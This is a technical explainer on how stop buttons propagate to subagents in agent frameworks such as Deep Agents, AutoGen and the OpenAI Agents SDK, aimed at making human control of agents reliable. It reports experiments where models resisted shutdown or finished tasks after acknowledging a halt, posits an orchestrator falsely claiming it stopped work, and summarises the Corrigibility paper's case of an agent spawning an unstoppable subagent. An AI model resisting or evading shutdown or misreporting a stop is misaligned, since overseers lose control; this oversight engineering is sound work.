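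The model will rely on the substitute result, so its wording matters. If the runtime reports that a command failed, the model may run it again and repeat an action that had already succeeded, such as publishing a package. A missing result alone doesn't show whether the call ever started. According to OpenHands, an unmatched action is typically waiting for approval or execution, but a call that the runtime cut off halfway has no result either. Unless the runtime also records when each tool started, the safest substitute result is that the outcome is unknown and the model should check.

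### Stopping immediately or waiting

A runtime can usually close a model call at any time, because this loses only text that the model could write again. Waiting for A's model to finish saves the release notes but doesn't prevent any damage. Interrupting a tool call, however, can leave changes half-finished.

A safe point protects only the consistency of the program's state, however. In the OpenClaw case, where an agent was deleting a user's email, each deletion command might have finished cleanly while adding to the damage. A rule against interrupting a running tool therefore works poorly for the stops that users need most urgently. A framework also can't determine in general whether finishing a tool call will do more harm than cutting it short, though the tool's developer may know and the user who pressed stop often does.

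A timeout is a reasonable compromise when nobody can make that judgement in time, but each level has to wait long enough for the level below it to clean up. A companion to core-be's proposal would make the "Stop All" button first ask each agent to cancel, then restart an agent only if its tasks had not ended within 8 seconds. The command has 5 seconds to clean up, so a restart after only 3 seconds would cut the cleanup short.

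Eino also lets a program call `Stop` more than once and make each call stricter than the last. CloudWeGo's example uses a timer to move from a safe-point stop to an immediate one after three seconds, but an application could instead make the second call when the user presses the stop button again. The developer in the release example could then press once, wait 20 seconds for A to finish the release notes, and press again to end B's tests.

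## When does a stop depend on the orchestrating model to pass it on?

A stop button reaches only the subagents that the application's code can find and cancel. Without that code, a user who wants to stop a background subagent has to ask the orchestrator in a message, and whether the subagent stops depends on how the orchestrating model responds. LangChain's Deep Agents works this way by default, because it gives the tool for cancelling a background subagent to the model and not to the user.

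### Inline and background subagents in Deep Agents

Deep Agents can stop an inline subagent only by stopping the orchestrator too. As of 23 November 2026, LangChain also does not allow sending the subagent new instructions while it is running. Deep Agents has no built-in way for the developer in the release example to keep A's release notes but drop B's tests.

LangChain's *Deep Agents v0.5* (2026) announced background subagents in April. Each subagent has its own thread, a conversation stored on a server under its own ID, and its runs there are separate from the orchestrator's. A subagent can therefore keep running after the orchestrator stops. LangChain does not describe any step that cancels a subagent's run when the orchestrator's run is stopped.

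In a beta feature, a background subagent that finishes while the orchestrator is idle starts a new orchestrator run to deliver its result. A developer who had stopped the release might then find the orchestrator running again. This happens only if both agents belong to the same deployment, and C and the orchestrator belong to different ones. Developers can turn the feature off by setting `notify_parent` to false.

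The orchestrating model manages background subagents with five tools:

| Tool | Effect on the subagent | What the model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `start_async_task` | Creates a thread and starts a run | A task ID |
| `check_async_task` | None | Current status, with any result, error or pending question |
| `update_async_task` | By default, cancels the current run and starts another on the same thread | Confirmation |
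| `cancel_async_task` | Cancels the run | Confirmation |
| `list_async_tasks` | None | The status of every tracked task |

The model can cancel a task only with its task ID, which is the ID of the subagent's thread. When a long conversation is compacted, the summary may omit that ID. The runtime therefore also keeps task records in `async_tasks`, a separate part of the orchestrator's state that summarising doesn't affect. The model can recover the ID by calling `list_async_tasks`.

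Each record holds the task ID, the agent's name, the thread and run IDs, the status and some timestamps. LangChain doesn't list a task description among the fields. If the orchestrating model has started two reviews with the same agent and the summary has dropped the details, the model may have trouble identifying which review the user wants to stop.

### Following a relayed stop to subagent C

Suppose the developer types "stop the dependency review". In the example, the message takes 6 minutes and 20 seconds to reach the orchestrating model because the runtime is waiting for B. C started with a description of its task, and Deep Agents doesn't forward later messages from the orchestrator's conversation, so the developer's message can reach C only through the orchestrating model. C continues its review until the model reads the message.

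The model then has to interpret the user's message as covering C. "Stop the dependency review" is clear, but "stop" alone is ambiguous. By the time the model reads it, A and B have finished, so the model may act as if nothing is left to stop, and C would run for another 23 minutes and 40 seconds. If the model instead interprets "stop" too broadly, it would cancel work that the user wanted to keep. One version of LangChain's standard instructions to the model describes the cancel tool, `cancel_async_subagent`, as a way to stop a job "that is no longer needed", but gives no rule for a general "stop" from the user.

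Next, the model has to copy C's task ID exactly. In its troubleshooting advice, LangChain says that some models shorten or reformat the ID, which makes the cancellation fail, and suggests trying another model or adding a line to the instructions. A program that kept the ID in a variable wouldn't have this problem. The model can look up the ID and try again, but if it doesn't notice the error, C keeps running.

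The orchestrating model also has to choose the right tool. If it sends "stop" through `update_async_task`, C's model has to read the message and act on it, and with the `"enqueue"` setting it would do so only after finishing the review. The orchestrating model might also call no tool and write that it has stopped the review. A developer who sees only the chat couldn't tell this from a real stop.

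Once the model calls `cancel_async_task` correctly, the runtime sends a cancel request to C's server and marks the task as cancelled. This requires no action from C's model. If the network or the server fails, the request can fail too, and C then continues. The section on resuming stopped runs covers what the server saves.

A subagent that has paused to ask for approval has no active run, so the tool only marks its task as cancelled. The approval request may stay open, and if the application still displays it, a late "yes" could make the subagent resume. For this reason, Joshi (2026) says in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions for agent runtimes, that a stop should withdraw every open approval request.

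Finally, the model should check that C has stopped. `list_async_tasks` can't confirm this, because it queries the server only about unfinished tasks and C is already recorded as "cancelled". `check_async_task` fetches the current status, but the instructions quoted above tell the model to use it only when the user explicitly asks for an update or a result. A model that followed them would report success based on the cancel tool's confirmation, without checking whether C was still running, and the developer would not know if it was.

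Even if every step works, the stop reaches only C. If C had started background subagents, they would be running on their own threads, and cancelling C would halt the only model that had their task IDs.

### Docker's background agents

Docker gives its orchestrating model a similar set of tools, including `stop_background_agent`, which cancels one task by its ID. As of 26 November 2026, its tools make it easier for the model to distinguish a stop that the runtime has accepted from one that is complete. A stopped task can still show `done: false` while its work is shutting down, and `wait_background_agents` waits until the work has ended.

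The same waiting tool can bring back the delay that background subagents are supposed to avoid. A call waits up to five minutes by default, or up to an hour if the orchestrating model sets a longer limit, and the model can't read new messages during the wait. Cancelling the wait frees the orchestrator but leaves all the tasks running, while shutting down the runtime stops them all. Docker's terminal interface shows how many background tasks are running, even after the orchestrator has finished, so the user can see whether any are left to stop.

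### Cancelling background subagents without the model

An application built on Deep Agents can bypass the model. Since version 0.7.26, `start_async_task` labels each subagent's thread with the ID of the orchestrator's thread, stored as `parent_thread_id`. This is another beta feature. LangChain shows how a program can use the label to find all of an orchestrator's subagents. It doesn't spell out the next step, but a program that has found the threads can cancel the runs on them. In outline, a stop button could do this:

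```python
async def stop_everything(thread):
    await cancel_active_runs(thread)
    for child in await find_subagent_threads(thread):
        await stop_everything(child)
```

The function cancels the orchestrator first so that the orchestrator can't start new subagents during the search. It then repeats the process for each subagent, including any that C has started in the background. In the release example, A and B would stop with the orchestrator, and C would receive its cancellation after a few network requests rather than after more than six minutes.

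A search covers one server, so the developer's program must also search the server where C runs. LangChain warns that anyone with access to a thread can edit its label, so the search can miss a subagent or find the wrong one. The program must also tell the orchestrating model what happened, or the model may restart a cancelled review in its next run. Joshi recommends that a stop request name who made it, and that the model get different messages for work that never started, work that didn't finish and work that another agent stopped.

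### What a model can do that a stop button can't

Users don't always ask for a stop explicitly. If a user writes "Don't bother with the dependencies, we checked them yesterday", a model can work out that the message refers to C and let the other work continue.

An orchestrating model can also ask a subagent to wrap up instead of cancelling it. If it cancels C, the findings so far stay in C's thread, unsummarised. If it sends C the update "stop reviewing and summarise what you have found", the developer gets a partial review. By default, an update interrupts C's current work but keeps its history, so C can write the summary from that. A lead agent in Claude Code can similarly ask a teammate to shut down.

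Cancelling a subtask may also require changing the plan. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which the orchestrating model can cancel a subtask that keeps hitting the same error or has gone to the wrong website. The model lists the subtask's ID in its decision, and ordinary code kills the process. The subtask then gets a placeholder result so tasks waiting for it can continue. The model's instructions advise it to revise the plan at the same time, to keep the placeholder out of the final answer. In the release example, if the orchestrator or a button cancelled C without changing the plan, the orchestrator might publish software that nobody had reviewed.

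However, stopping some subagents and sparing others doesn't always require a model. A list with a stop button for each task lets the user choose which to stop, and a runtime can sometimes select them automatically. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (*Airlock*, 2026) built a runtime that records which agents have read which data. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the runtime stops only the work that the output has reached.

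Airlock was tested on a smart-home service in which an assistant had read a corrupted schedule. When the alert came late, blocking the schedule at its source still let 13 faulty lamp commands through per run. Blocking all device commands stopped those, but also blocked 10 commands from an unrelated agent. Airlock stopped the faulty commands and let the other 10 through. But it relies on an alert to identify the faulty output, and it can't interpret a user's "don't bother".

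### The case for a runtime stop

A runtime stop works even when the orchestrator is busy, as when it is waiting for B in the release example. It also avoids the risk that the orchestrator will misread the message, shorten an ID or call the wrong tool.

The risk of such mistakes grows if each agent has to pass the stop on to its own subagents. If each model does so correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, the stop is passed on by all $d$ models with probability $p^d$. If $p$ were 95%, three models would all pass it on 86% of the time. Docker allows up to 10 nested delegations, and a stop that depended on 10 models would be passed on by all of them 60% of the time.

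The orchestrating model may also refuse to pass on a stop. Fortune (2026) reported that in some experiments, models resisted their own shutdown or acted to prevent the shutdown of other models.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often orchestrating models pass a stop on, so the value of $p$ is unknown. The closest benchmarks test other things. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recorded conversation and lets the agent stop, postpone, refuse or check the request's signature, but none of these options involves telling a subagent. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests how orchestrators handle messages from subagents, such as late or duplicate reports, rather than whether they pass messages down. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, the user sometimes withdraws part of a request, but a single agent does all the work.

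*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared asking an agent to halt with forcing it to, again with single agents. The order to halt appeared in the output of a tool the agent was using. The six models tested stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%) when the choice was left to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, and none of the other five stopped in more than 5 of 20. When the runtime checked for the same order and ended the loop itself, all 120 runs stopped, as the design guarantees.

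The 23% is a poor estimate for relayed stops. Several of the models were old, and a model has good reason to distrust orders in tool output, whereas a relayed stop starts with the user's own message. But another of Munirathinam's experiments, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, suggests that a stop can fail even after it is delivered. When the order came as a message in the conversation, the agents acknowledged it in all 20 runs and finished the task anyway. Because models differ widely, developers who rely on relaying should test it with their model, and again after changing models.

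Runtime stops sometimes fail too. One that Joshi tested, with scripted replies in place of a model, did stop the subagents as well. But Joshi also pressed Ctrl+C during a 30-second command in the same program's single-command mode, and in all three trials the program reported an abort at once while the command ran to its end. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks, including LangGraph, and found cases in which a tool completed its action after the program had received notice that the run was cancelled. These failures aren't a reason to relay stops through the orchestrating model, because a relayed stop also ends in a runtime cancellation and can fail in the same ways.

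### Shutdown and subagents in *Corrigibility*

Theorists discussed whether a shutdown should extend to subagents long before these products existed. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers future agents capable enough to resist shutdown, and calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. One of its requirements is that an agent should have a reason to create subagents "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands".

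Their model helps to explain why this needs a separate requirement. An agent takes an action $a_1$, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a second action $a_2$. The agent tries to maximise a score, and a simple score for the case where they press the button is

$$U_S(a_1, \text{pressed}, a_2) = \begin{cases} c_{\text{high}} & \text{if } a_2 \text{ is a shutdown} \\ c_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

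This score does not depend on the first action, so an agent could use $a_1$ to start a subagent with no stop button, then shut itself down and still receive $c_{\text{high}}$ while the subagent kept running. To prevent this, the definition of a shutdown would have to cover subagents too. The user has a similar problem when an orchestrator stops replying while C continues its review, although the cause there is ordinary software design rather than an incentive.

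Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements. One approach they examined, utility indifference, adjusts the score so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) notes that such an agent has no incentive to avoid creating subagents that resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the requirement on subagents and offers proofs for a design that ranks safety above performance.

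Today's products can meet the requirement with ordinary code, as long as the runtime creates every subagent. Soares and colleagues considered it straightforward to make simpler agents shut down at the press of a button. In Deep Agents, `start_async_task` labels each thread without relying on the model to do so, and the code behind a stop button can use that label to find the thread. But an agent with command-line access might start another agent by running a command. That agent would have no label, so a search for the orchestrator's subagents would miss it.

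## How do AutoGen teams stop?

AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for applications with several agents, groups agents into teams. An ordinary program, the group chat manager, picks which agent speaks next, so no orchestrating model has to pass on a stop request. When stopping a team, developers can either let the current agent finish its response or cancel the work immediately.

The user's program sends the task to the manager, which shares it with every agent and requests a response from one. The response goes to the rest of the team, and the manager picks the next speaker. In a `RoundRobinGroupChat`, the agents take turns in a fixed order. In a `SelectorGroupChat`, a model chooses the next speaker based on the conversation so far, as Microsoft explained in an October 2024 tutorial.

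After each agent's response, the team's manager tests a termination condition chosen by the developer. According to Microsoft's *Termination*, a tutorial for AutoGen 0.4.2, the condition receives the messages since its last test and returns either a stop message or nothing. The manager tests the condition only once per response, after any inner messages such as tool calls.

### Finishing the current response

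`ExternalTermination` is a condition that code outside the team can switch on by calling its `set()` function. Microsoft suggests it for "Stop" buttons. After the call, the current agent finishes its response, the manager checks the condition, and the run ends before another agent responds.

The wait can be long because one response may take many steps. An example on the introductory page of Microsoft's AutoGen sets `max_tool_iterations=10` for a web-browsing agent, which allows up to ten rounds of tool calls per response. A stop requested during the first round would have to wait for all the remaining rounds to finish. Eino can stop sooner because its safe points fall within a response.

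Developers can combine conditions. `external | MaxMessageTermination(20)` ends the run when the user presses the button or the conversation reaches 20 messages. With `&` instead, pressing the button would not end the run until the conversation had also reached 20 messages.

A team resets its termination condition at the end of each run. If the user presses the stop button just after that, the condition stays set and would probably end the next run the first time the team checks it. An application can avoid this by disabling the button between runs.

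### Conditions that depend on a model's words

Some of AutoGen's other conditions rely on what a model writes. The table draws on Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, the reference for version 0.5.1.

| Condition | The team stops when | Does it depend on a model's output? |
|---|---|---|
| `ExternalTermination` | Outside code calls `set()` | No |
| `MaxMessageTermination` | The conversation reaches a number of messages | No |
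| `TimeoutTermination` | A number of seconds has passed | No |
| `TokenUsageTermination` | The agents have used a number of tokens | Only on its length |
| `SourceMatchTermination` | A named agent responds | Only if a model picks the speakers |
| `TextMentionTermination` | A given text appears in a message | Yes |
| `HandoffTermination` | An agent hands over to a named target | Yes |
| `FunctionCallTermination` | A named tool returns a result | Yes, because a model has to call the tool |

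In Microsoft's tutorial, a writer and a critic work on a haiku about the weather in Paris. The critic's instructions tell it to write "APPROVE" once the writer has dealt with its feedback. When the only stopping condition was a limit of three messages, the team carried on after the critic wrote "APPROVE", and the writer used the last message to say thank you. With an added condition that looked for the word, the team stopped as soon as the critic wrote it.

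A text condition looks for a string regardless of its meaning. It would end the run if a critic wrote "I can't APPROVE this yet" and would miss an approval phrased in other words. Developers can limit the search to messages from particular agents, such as the critic, so that the run doesn't end when the writer quotes the critic's instructions. A text condition is a reasonable way to detect that a task is complete, but the team also needs a message limit or an external stop.

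The manager tests all these conditions at the same point, including the ones that don't depend on a model. A `TimeoutTermination` of 60 seconds therefore can't interrupt a six-minute test command. If an agent never responds, the manager never tests the timeout.

### Following the cancellation token

A `CancellationToken` stops a team without waiting for the manager's next test. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._base_group_chat* (as of June 2026) describes it as a way to "kill the task immediately", but warns that using it may leave the team in an inconsistent state and may not reset the termination condition.

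The user's program creates the cancellation token and passes it to the team's `run()` function. The team attaches the token to the message that starts the manager. The team also links the token to its own wait for the next piece of output, so cancelling the token ends that wait.

After that, the token travels with the messages between the manager and the agents. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_core._single_threaded_agent_runtime*, the code for AutoGen's in-process runtime, puts a token in the envelope of every message and gives it to the receiving agent. If a sender leaves the token out, the runtime creates a new one that isn't connected to the stop button, so every sender has to pass on the original.

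Cancelling the token ends the sender's wait for an answer, but the runtime doesn't cancel the receiving agent's task, so the agent's own code has to respond to the cancellation. AutoGen's standard `AssistantAgent` passes the token to its model request and to each tool it calls, according to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._assistant_agent* for version 0.5.2.

In that version, however, if the developer turns on `reflect_on_tool_use`, the agent makes another model request after its tools finish. The agent doesn't pass the cancellation token to this request, so cancelling doesn't close it. The option is off by default unless the developer asks for structured output. Later versions may behave differently.

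### When a tool ignores the token

If a tool never checks the cancellation token, the agent waits for the tool to finish, saves its result, and continues without checking the token itself. With reflection on, the agent in version 0.5.2 would then make another model request, perhaps minutes after the user pressed stop.

The user's program also waits. By default, each team has its own runtime, and after a cancellation, `run()` doesn't return until that runtime has no messages left to process. The program gets the cancellation error only after the slow tool ends, so the stop button can seem to have failed.

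`AssistantAgent` runs parallel tool calls through Python's `gather` function. If one call raises a cancellation error, `gather` passes the error on immediately and leaves the other calls running.

Suppose the release orchestrator were an `AssistantAgent` that called A and B as tools, and the cancellation token reached both. A's model request would close, and the orchestrator would stop waiting because of the resulting error. If B's test tool ignored the token, the tests could run for another six minutes, even though `run()` had already reported the cancellation.

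The agent saves the model's tool calls before it runs them and saves the results afterwards. A cancellation in between leaves calls without results, and the program may have to fill in the missing results before the team can continue.

### Stopping a writer and a critic mid-reply

Suppose the writer has delivered a poem and the critic is halfway through its feedback when the user presses stop. Neither agent is using tools. According to the source code and the tutorial, the two methods leave the team as follows:

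| | `ExternalTermination` | `CancellationToken` |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's feedback | Complete | Missing |
| Critic's history | Task, poem and feedback | Task and poem |
| Writer can respond to the feedback | Yes, in the next run | No |
| What `run()` gives the program | All messages and the reason for stopping | A cancellation error |
| Termination condition | Reset | Possibly not reset |

The critic saves incoming messages before it calls the model but saves its own reply only after the model has finished, so the half-written feedback is lost. If the application displays text as the model writes it, the user may have read part of the feedback. A follow-up such as "use the critic's first suggestion" would then refer to text that neither agent has.

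A team should be able to continue after an external stop, which ends the run at the same point in the cycle as a message limit does. In Microsoft's tutorial, a message limit stopped the team just after the critic had asked for a change, and a second call with no new task let the writer revise the poem.

After a cancellation, an AutoGen team's next run is harder to predict. The team clears its output queue and marks itself as no longer running, but it doesn't undo changes in the agents or the manager. In a team where a writer and a critic take turns, if the manager has already moved past the critic, the writer speaks next without any feedback. The old message count can also carry over, so with a limit of three messages and two already counted, the next run might stop after one reply.

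Calling the team's `reset()` function removes the inconsistency but also clears the agents' histories. A better option is to call `save_state()` after each clean stop. If the program later cancels a run with the token, it can restore the saved state with `load_state()`, but it should reset the termination condition separately. Microsoft advises against saving while the team is running because the saved state may also be inconsistent.

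AutoGen also has a `pause()` function, experimental since version 0.4.9, but it is a poor substitute for either way of stopping a team. It calls each agent's pause function, which does nothing by default, and it doesn't make `run()` return.

A stop button can try the external stop first and use the token only if the agent takes too long:

```python
run_task = asyncio.create_task(
    team.run(task=task, cancellation_token=token)
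)

async def on_stop():
    external.set()
    done, _ = await asyncio.wait({run_task}, timeout=30)
    if not done:
        token.cancel()
```

With this code, the critic has 30 seconds to finish its feedback. After a program calls `token.cancel()`, it should treat the team's state as unreliable, even if the next run appears to work.

### Nested teams and separate processes

A team can be a member of another team. The outer manager treats the inner team's entire run as one response, so an external stop on the outer team takes effect only after the inner team finishes. The developer can shorten this delay by giving the inner team its own `ExternalTermination` and triggering both conditions. Sharing one condition between the teams is risky because the inner team resets it when its run ends, possibly before the outer manager has checked it.

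The token can also reach an inner team if the code running that team passes it on. The inner team then stops waiting for output, but its `run()` still waits for its own runtime to become idle, so a tool that ignores the token delays both teams. If the code doesn't pass the token on, the inner team continues until one of its own conditions ends the run, and the outer team's `run()` can't return before then.

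When a team's agents run in separate processes, they can't share the token object, so the runtime connecting them has to send the cancellation as a message. Such a team can't use the default in-process runtime, so the developer has to supply another one. With a supplied runtime, Microsoft's code marks the team as stopped without waiting for its agents to become idle, which makes the error from `run()` weaker evidence that they have stopped. If C belonged to such a team, the developer could receive a cancellation error while C was still reviewing code. The team would then accept a new run, and C's late messages could end up in that run's output.

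### AutoGen's status and Microsoft Agent Framework

As of August 2026, AutoGen was in maintenance mode. According to Microsoft, it will get no new features, its community manages it, and contributors can submit only bug fixes, security patches and documentation improvements. Microsoft directs new users to AutoGen's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework 1.0, which it describes as ready for production.

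The new framework can resume a workflow from a checkpoint. Weights & Biases' *The Microsoft Agent Framework* explains that a checkpoint holds the messages waiting for delivery, the data the workflow's components share, and any state a component has marked for saving. In Microsoft's documentation as of June 2026, a program resumes by passing the checkpoint's ID to `workflow.run()`. It can use a newly built copy of the workflow, so a run can continue after the original program has ended. The interface is still changing. Microsoft's example in February 2026 used a separate function, `run_stream()`.

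In C#, a custom component has to save its own state to the checkpoint. Microsoft's example component does this with its list of messages. If a critic kept its feedback in such a list and the developer forgot to save it, the workflow would resume without the feedback.

The function that saves this state accepts a `CancellationToken`, C#'s standard object for cooperative cancellation. A program can use it to cancel the save, but the parameter doesn't determine what happens to a model request or tool that is running when the user presses stop. Developers who move from AutoGen should test that case with a slow tool, and check that the tool has stopped and the workflow has returned.

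## How does the OpenAI Agents SDK stop a run with several agents?

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents in Python or TypeScript, offers two ways to combine them. A handoff passes the conversation to another agent within the same loop, while an agent used as a tool runs a second loop inside the first. A call to `cancel()` stops the outer loop, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee in its cancellation guide that the call also stops the inner one.

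### Handoffs and agents used as tools

OpenAI says that the same loop continues with the new agent after a handoff. A stop therefore has to end only one loop, whichever agent is active.

An agent used as a tool works like the `research` function in the first section. In a change proposed in July 2025 (vrtnis, 2025), the tool calls `Runner.run_streamed()` on the inner agent. This call creates a result object separate from the outer run's. If the release orchestrator used A and B as tools, stopping the run would mean ending three loops.

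The inner loop can also be hard to see. In *Getting Agent events with agents-as-tools*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users couldn't find a way to show the inner agent's tool calls in the outer run's stream. One of them gave up on the SDK's approach and wrote the code separately. seratch (2025), an SDK maintainer, proposed a feature in December to pass on events from the nested run. Without those events, an application can't show the user which of B's commands a stop would cut off.

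### Cancelling a streamed run

To show progress, a program starts the run with `Runner.run_streamed()` and reads events from the result as they arrive. *Streaming*, the SDK's guide to these runs (in an edition that covers GPT-5.4), describes two ways to stop one. `result.cancel()` stops the run immediately, while `result.cancel(mode="after_turn")` lets the current turn, meaning one step, finish first.

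The table shows what these definitions imply at different moments.

| When the stop arrives | `cancel()` | `cancel(mode="after_turn")` |
|---|---|---|
| The model is writing its final answer | The user gets part of the answer | The model finishes the answer |
| The model is writing a tool call | The tool never starts | The tool runs to its end, then the run stops |
| A tool is running | The run stops, but the tool's work may continue outside the program | The tool finishes, but the model doesn't read its result |

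With A and B as tools, `after_turn` would take 6 minutes and 20 seconds to stop the release orchestrator. A typed message takes just as long to reach the model, but `after_turn` prevents another model call that could start more work. The immediate mode loses A's release notes and may leave B's test command running.

After either call, the program should keep reading the stream until it ends, because the SDK may still be saving the conversation, recording approvals or compacting the history after the last visible text. If an `after_turn` stop followed a tool call and the work is to continue, the guide advises running `result.last_agent` again with the saved history before adding a new user message. After a handoff, `last_agent` is the specialist that took over, so the work resumes with the specialist rather than the original agent.

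### Where the SDK checks for an `after_turn` stop

`after_turn` is a form of cooperative cancellation, so the delay depends on where the loop checks for it. habema (2025) proposed moving these checks in November 2025. According to the proposal, the Python SDK checked after a handoff and after a completed turn. habema wanted to replace both checks with these two:

- after the model finishes its reply and before any tools run, but only if the reply contains no tool calls or handoffs
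- after the tools finish and before the SDK decides what to do next

The first proposed check would have let a run stop without passing through the code that handles tools. The second would also have covered handoffs and final answers, and the SDK would have saved the session before exiting. A maintainer replied that he was not yet sure the extra code was reasonable, and habema closed the proposal three days later, on 17 November, apparently without a merge. The two checks are therefore probably not in the SDK.

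The proposal wouldn't have helped B in any case, because neither the old checks nor the new ones happen inside a tool call, and an agent used as a tool runs entirely inside one. If B's agent had taken over through a handoff instead, its steps would have been part of the only loop. An `after_turn` stop would then have taken effect when the test command ended, 20 seconds before B finished its report. An agent with dozens of steps left could stop hours sooner after a handoff than when run as a tool.

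### Does `cancel()` reach an agent running as a tool?

*Streaming* doesn't cover this case, but the way `cancel()` was added suggests that its immediate mode should usually work. When handrew (2025) offered in April to help add the function, a maintainer suggested that it "just cancel all the asyncio.tasks" and pushed a fix the same day. If the tool waits for the inner run to return, Python's cancellation exception should pass into the inner run and end it.

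Cancelling the tool is less certain to stop an inner run that streams its events. In vrtnis's code, `run_streamed()` returns a result object while the inner loop runs separately. The cancellation would interrupt the code that reads the inner agent's events, but the inner loop might continue unless something cancels it too.

An issue report suggests that cancellations can get lost at this point. In *Streaming is blocking and cannot be cancelled*, varunursekar described a test with a tool that sleeps for 120 seconds. The program used Python's `asyncio.wait_for` to give up if no event arrived within 5 seconds. According to the report, the timeout's cancellation never reached `stream_events()`, so the program didn't time out as expected. The issue has no assignee, linked fix or reply, and the only SDK version it gives is the sample number in the form. It may no longer apply to current versions.

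One possible cause is that the stream catches the cancellation and then waits for the run to finish, which would delay `wait_for` because it doesn't return until the code it cancelled has ended. A program can avoid depending on this behavior by using a timer that calls `result.cancel()` directly. If the fault is still there, it could also affect a tool that reads an inner agent's stream, because an outer cancellation would reach the stream the same way varunursekar's timeout did.

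In `after_turn` mode, the outer run waits for the tool to finish, so the inner agent would normally carry on through all its remaining steps despite the request to stop.

A developer can avoid both uncertainties by keeping a list of the inner runs and cancelling each one. In outline:

```python
inner_runs = {}

@function_tool
async def test_software(task: str) -> str:
    inner = Runner.run_streamed(tester, input=task)
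    inner_runs[id(inner)] = inner
    try:
        async for _ in inner.stream_events():
            pass
        return str(inner.final_output or "No final answer.")
    finally:
        del inner_runs[id(inner)]

def on_stop(outer):
    outer.cancel(mode="after_turn")
    for inner in list(inner_runs.values()):
        inner.cancel()
```

The stop button stops the inner runs immediately but lets the outer run continue until its own check. The inner runs' tools return a short result, and the outer run then reaches its check and stops. Every tool call in the orchestrator's history therefore has a result, but stopping the outer run immediately might not ensure this. A and B should both end almost immediately.

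The outline needs testing with a slow tool because of varunursekar's report. The tester's own tools still have to kill any processes they start, and a program that serves several users needs a separate list for each outer run.

### Approval requests and saved state

The SDK's "interruptions" are tool calls waiting for a person's approval and have nothing to do with a stop button. When the SDK pauses a run for one, the stream ends, and the result may contain no final answer. According to OpenAI's *Results and state*, the result lists the pending calls under `interruptions`. The program converts the result into a `RunState`, the SDK's form of checkpoint:

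```python
state = result.to_state()
for request in result.interruptions:
    if user_approves(request):
        state.approve(request)
    else:
        state.reject(request)
result = Runner.run_streamed(agent, state)
```

The program can also store the state and resume later, for instance when the reviewer is away until the next day. In the guide's example, the agent has to delete temporary files, and the code approves every request without asking anyone. A real application would ask the user instead.

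Rejecting a request doesn't stop the run, because the model can try something else once the program resumes from the saved state. Calling `cancel()` while the run is paused has no effect, because the loop has already ended. If the user wants to end the work at that point, the application has to discard the saved state and remove the approval prompt, in line with Joshi's advice that a stop should withdraw open requests.

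A handoff doesn't complicate this, because the specialist's tool calls belong to the same run. When an agent is used as a tool, both its loop and the orchestrator's have to pause. Suppose B, the agent used as a tool, needs approval to publish a test package. B's run stops without a final answer, so the orchestrator's tool call has no result. The application holds only the orchestrator's result object, so B's interruption has to appear in the outer run's `interruptions` for the user to see the request. The outer `RunState` also has to include enough of B's state for B to continue. Neither *Results and state* nor *Streaming* explains how the SDK handles this. Developers should test it with a nested tool that requires approval, and check that B resumes where it paused instead of starting over.

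A developer who starts the inner run by hand, as in the earlier outline, has to do this work too. The outlined code would return "No final answer." when B was only waiting for approval, and the orchestrating model might treat this as a test failure. The tool should first check `inner.interruptions`, get the user's decision, and resume the inner run from its own state.

### Sessions and turns in the hosted Agents API

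OpenAI also runs agents on its own servers through its Agents API, which was in beta in autumn 2026. A session holds the agent's settings, conversation and saved work. A turn is one cycle of work within a session and can include many steps. According to OpenAI, a message starts a new turn if the session is idle and steers the current turn if one is in progress.

To stop the work, the application sends an `agent.session.input.cancel` event. The server cancels the current turn but keeps the session, so the user can continue the conversation with a new message.

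Closing the connection doesn't stop a turn, because the turn runs on OpenAI's servers whether or not anyone reads its output. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* includes a program that prints a session's events, and pressing Ctrl+C in that program only stops the user from watching. A stop button that just closes the stream would therefore hide the output while the turn kept running.

Deleting the session is more drastic than cancelling the turn, but it doesn't confirm an immediate stop either. OpenAI warns that physical cleanup may continue after the session disappears from the API, and recommends cancelling the turn if the user wants to keep the conversation.

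### What cancelling a turn does to hosted subagents

A developer can let a hosted agent create subagents by setting `multi_agent.enabled` to true. By default, up to six subagents can run at once, not counting the main agent. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes the tools that the runtime gives the main agent to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. Each subagent has its own turns, which carry a `subagent_id`; this field is null for the main agent's turns.

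OpenAI's API reference, *Agents*, defines the cancel event in one sentence: "Cancels the session's active turn." OpenAI's guides to sessions and subagents don't specify what happens to subagents running at that moment. The singular "turn" suggests that the event may cancel only the main agent's turn, but the server could also cancel the subagents' turns. Because all the agents in a session share one set of files, a subagent that kept running could edit files that the user believed were safe to work on.

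An application can send three kinds of input to a session: a message, a cancellation or the result of a function. None of them has a field for a subagent's ID. To stop only B, the application would have to send a message such as "stop the tests" and rely on the main agent's model to use its interrupt tool. This relayed stop has the risks described earlier.

If the model interrupts B, B's current turn ends but B remains available for more work. The API has a separate action for closing a subagent and another for resuming a closed one.

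The server reports when a subagent's turn completes, fails or is cancelled, so the application can find out what happened. However, OpenAI's sample code for reading these events raises an error and closes the stream as soon as the main agent's turn is cancelled. A developer who copied it would miss any later events showing how the subagents' turns ended.

A safer stop button would keep the stream open after sending the cancellation, list the session's subagents and their turns, and wait until every turn had ended before telling the user that the work had stopped. *Observability and usage* shows how to list the subagents and turns. The session's status may also help, since the reference defines an idle session as one with no turn in progress, but developers should check that this includes subagent turns. If a command seems to have kept running, developers can use the turn ID in its record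 to find the agent that ran it.

### Stopping subagents in the Responses API

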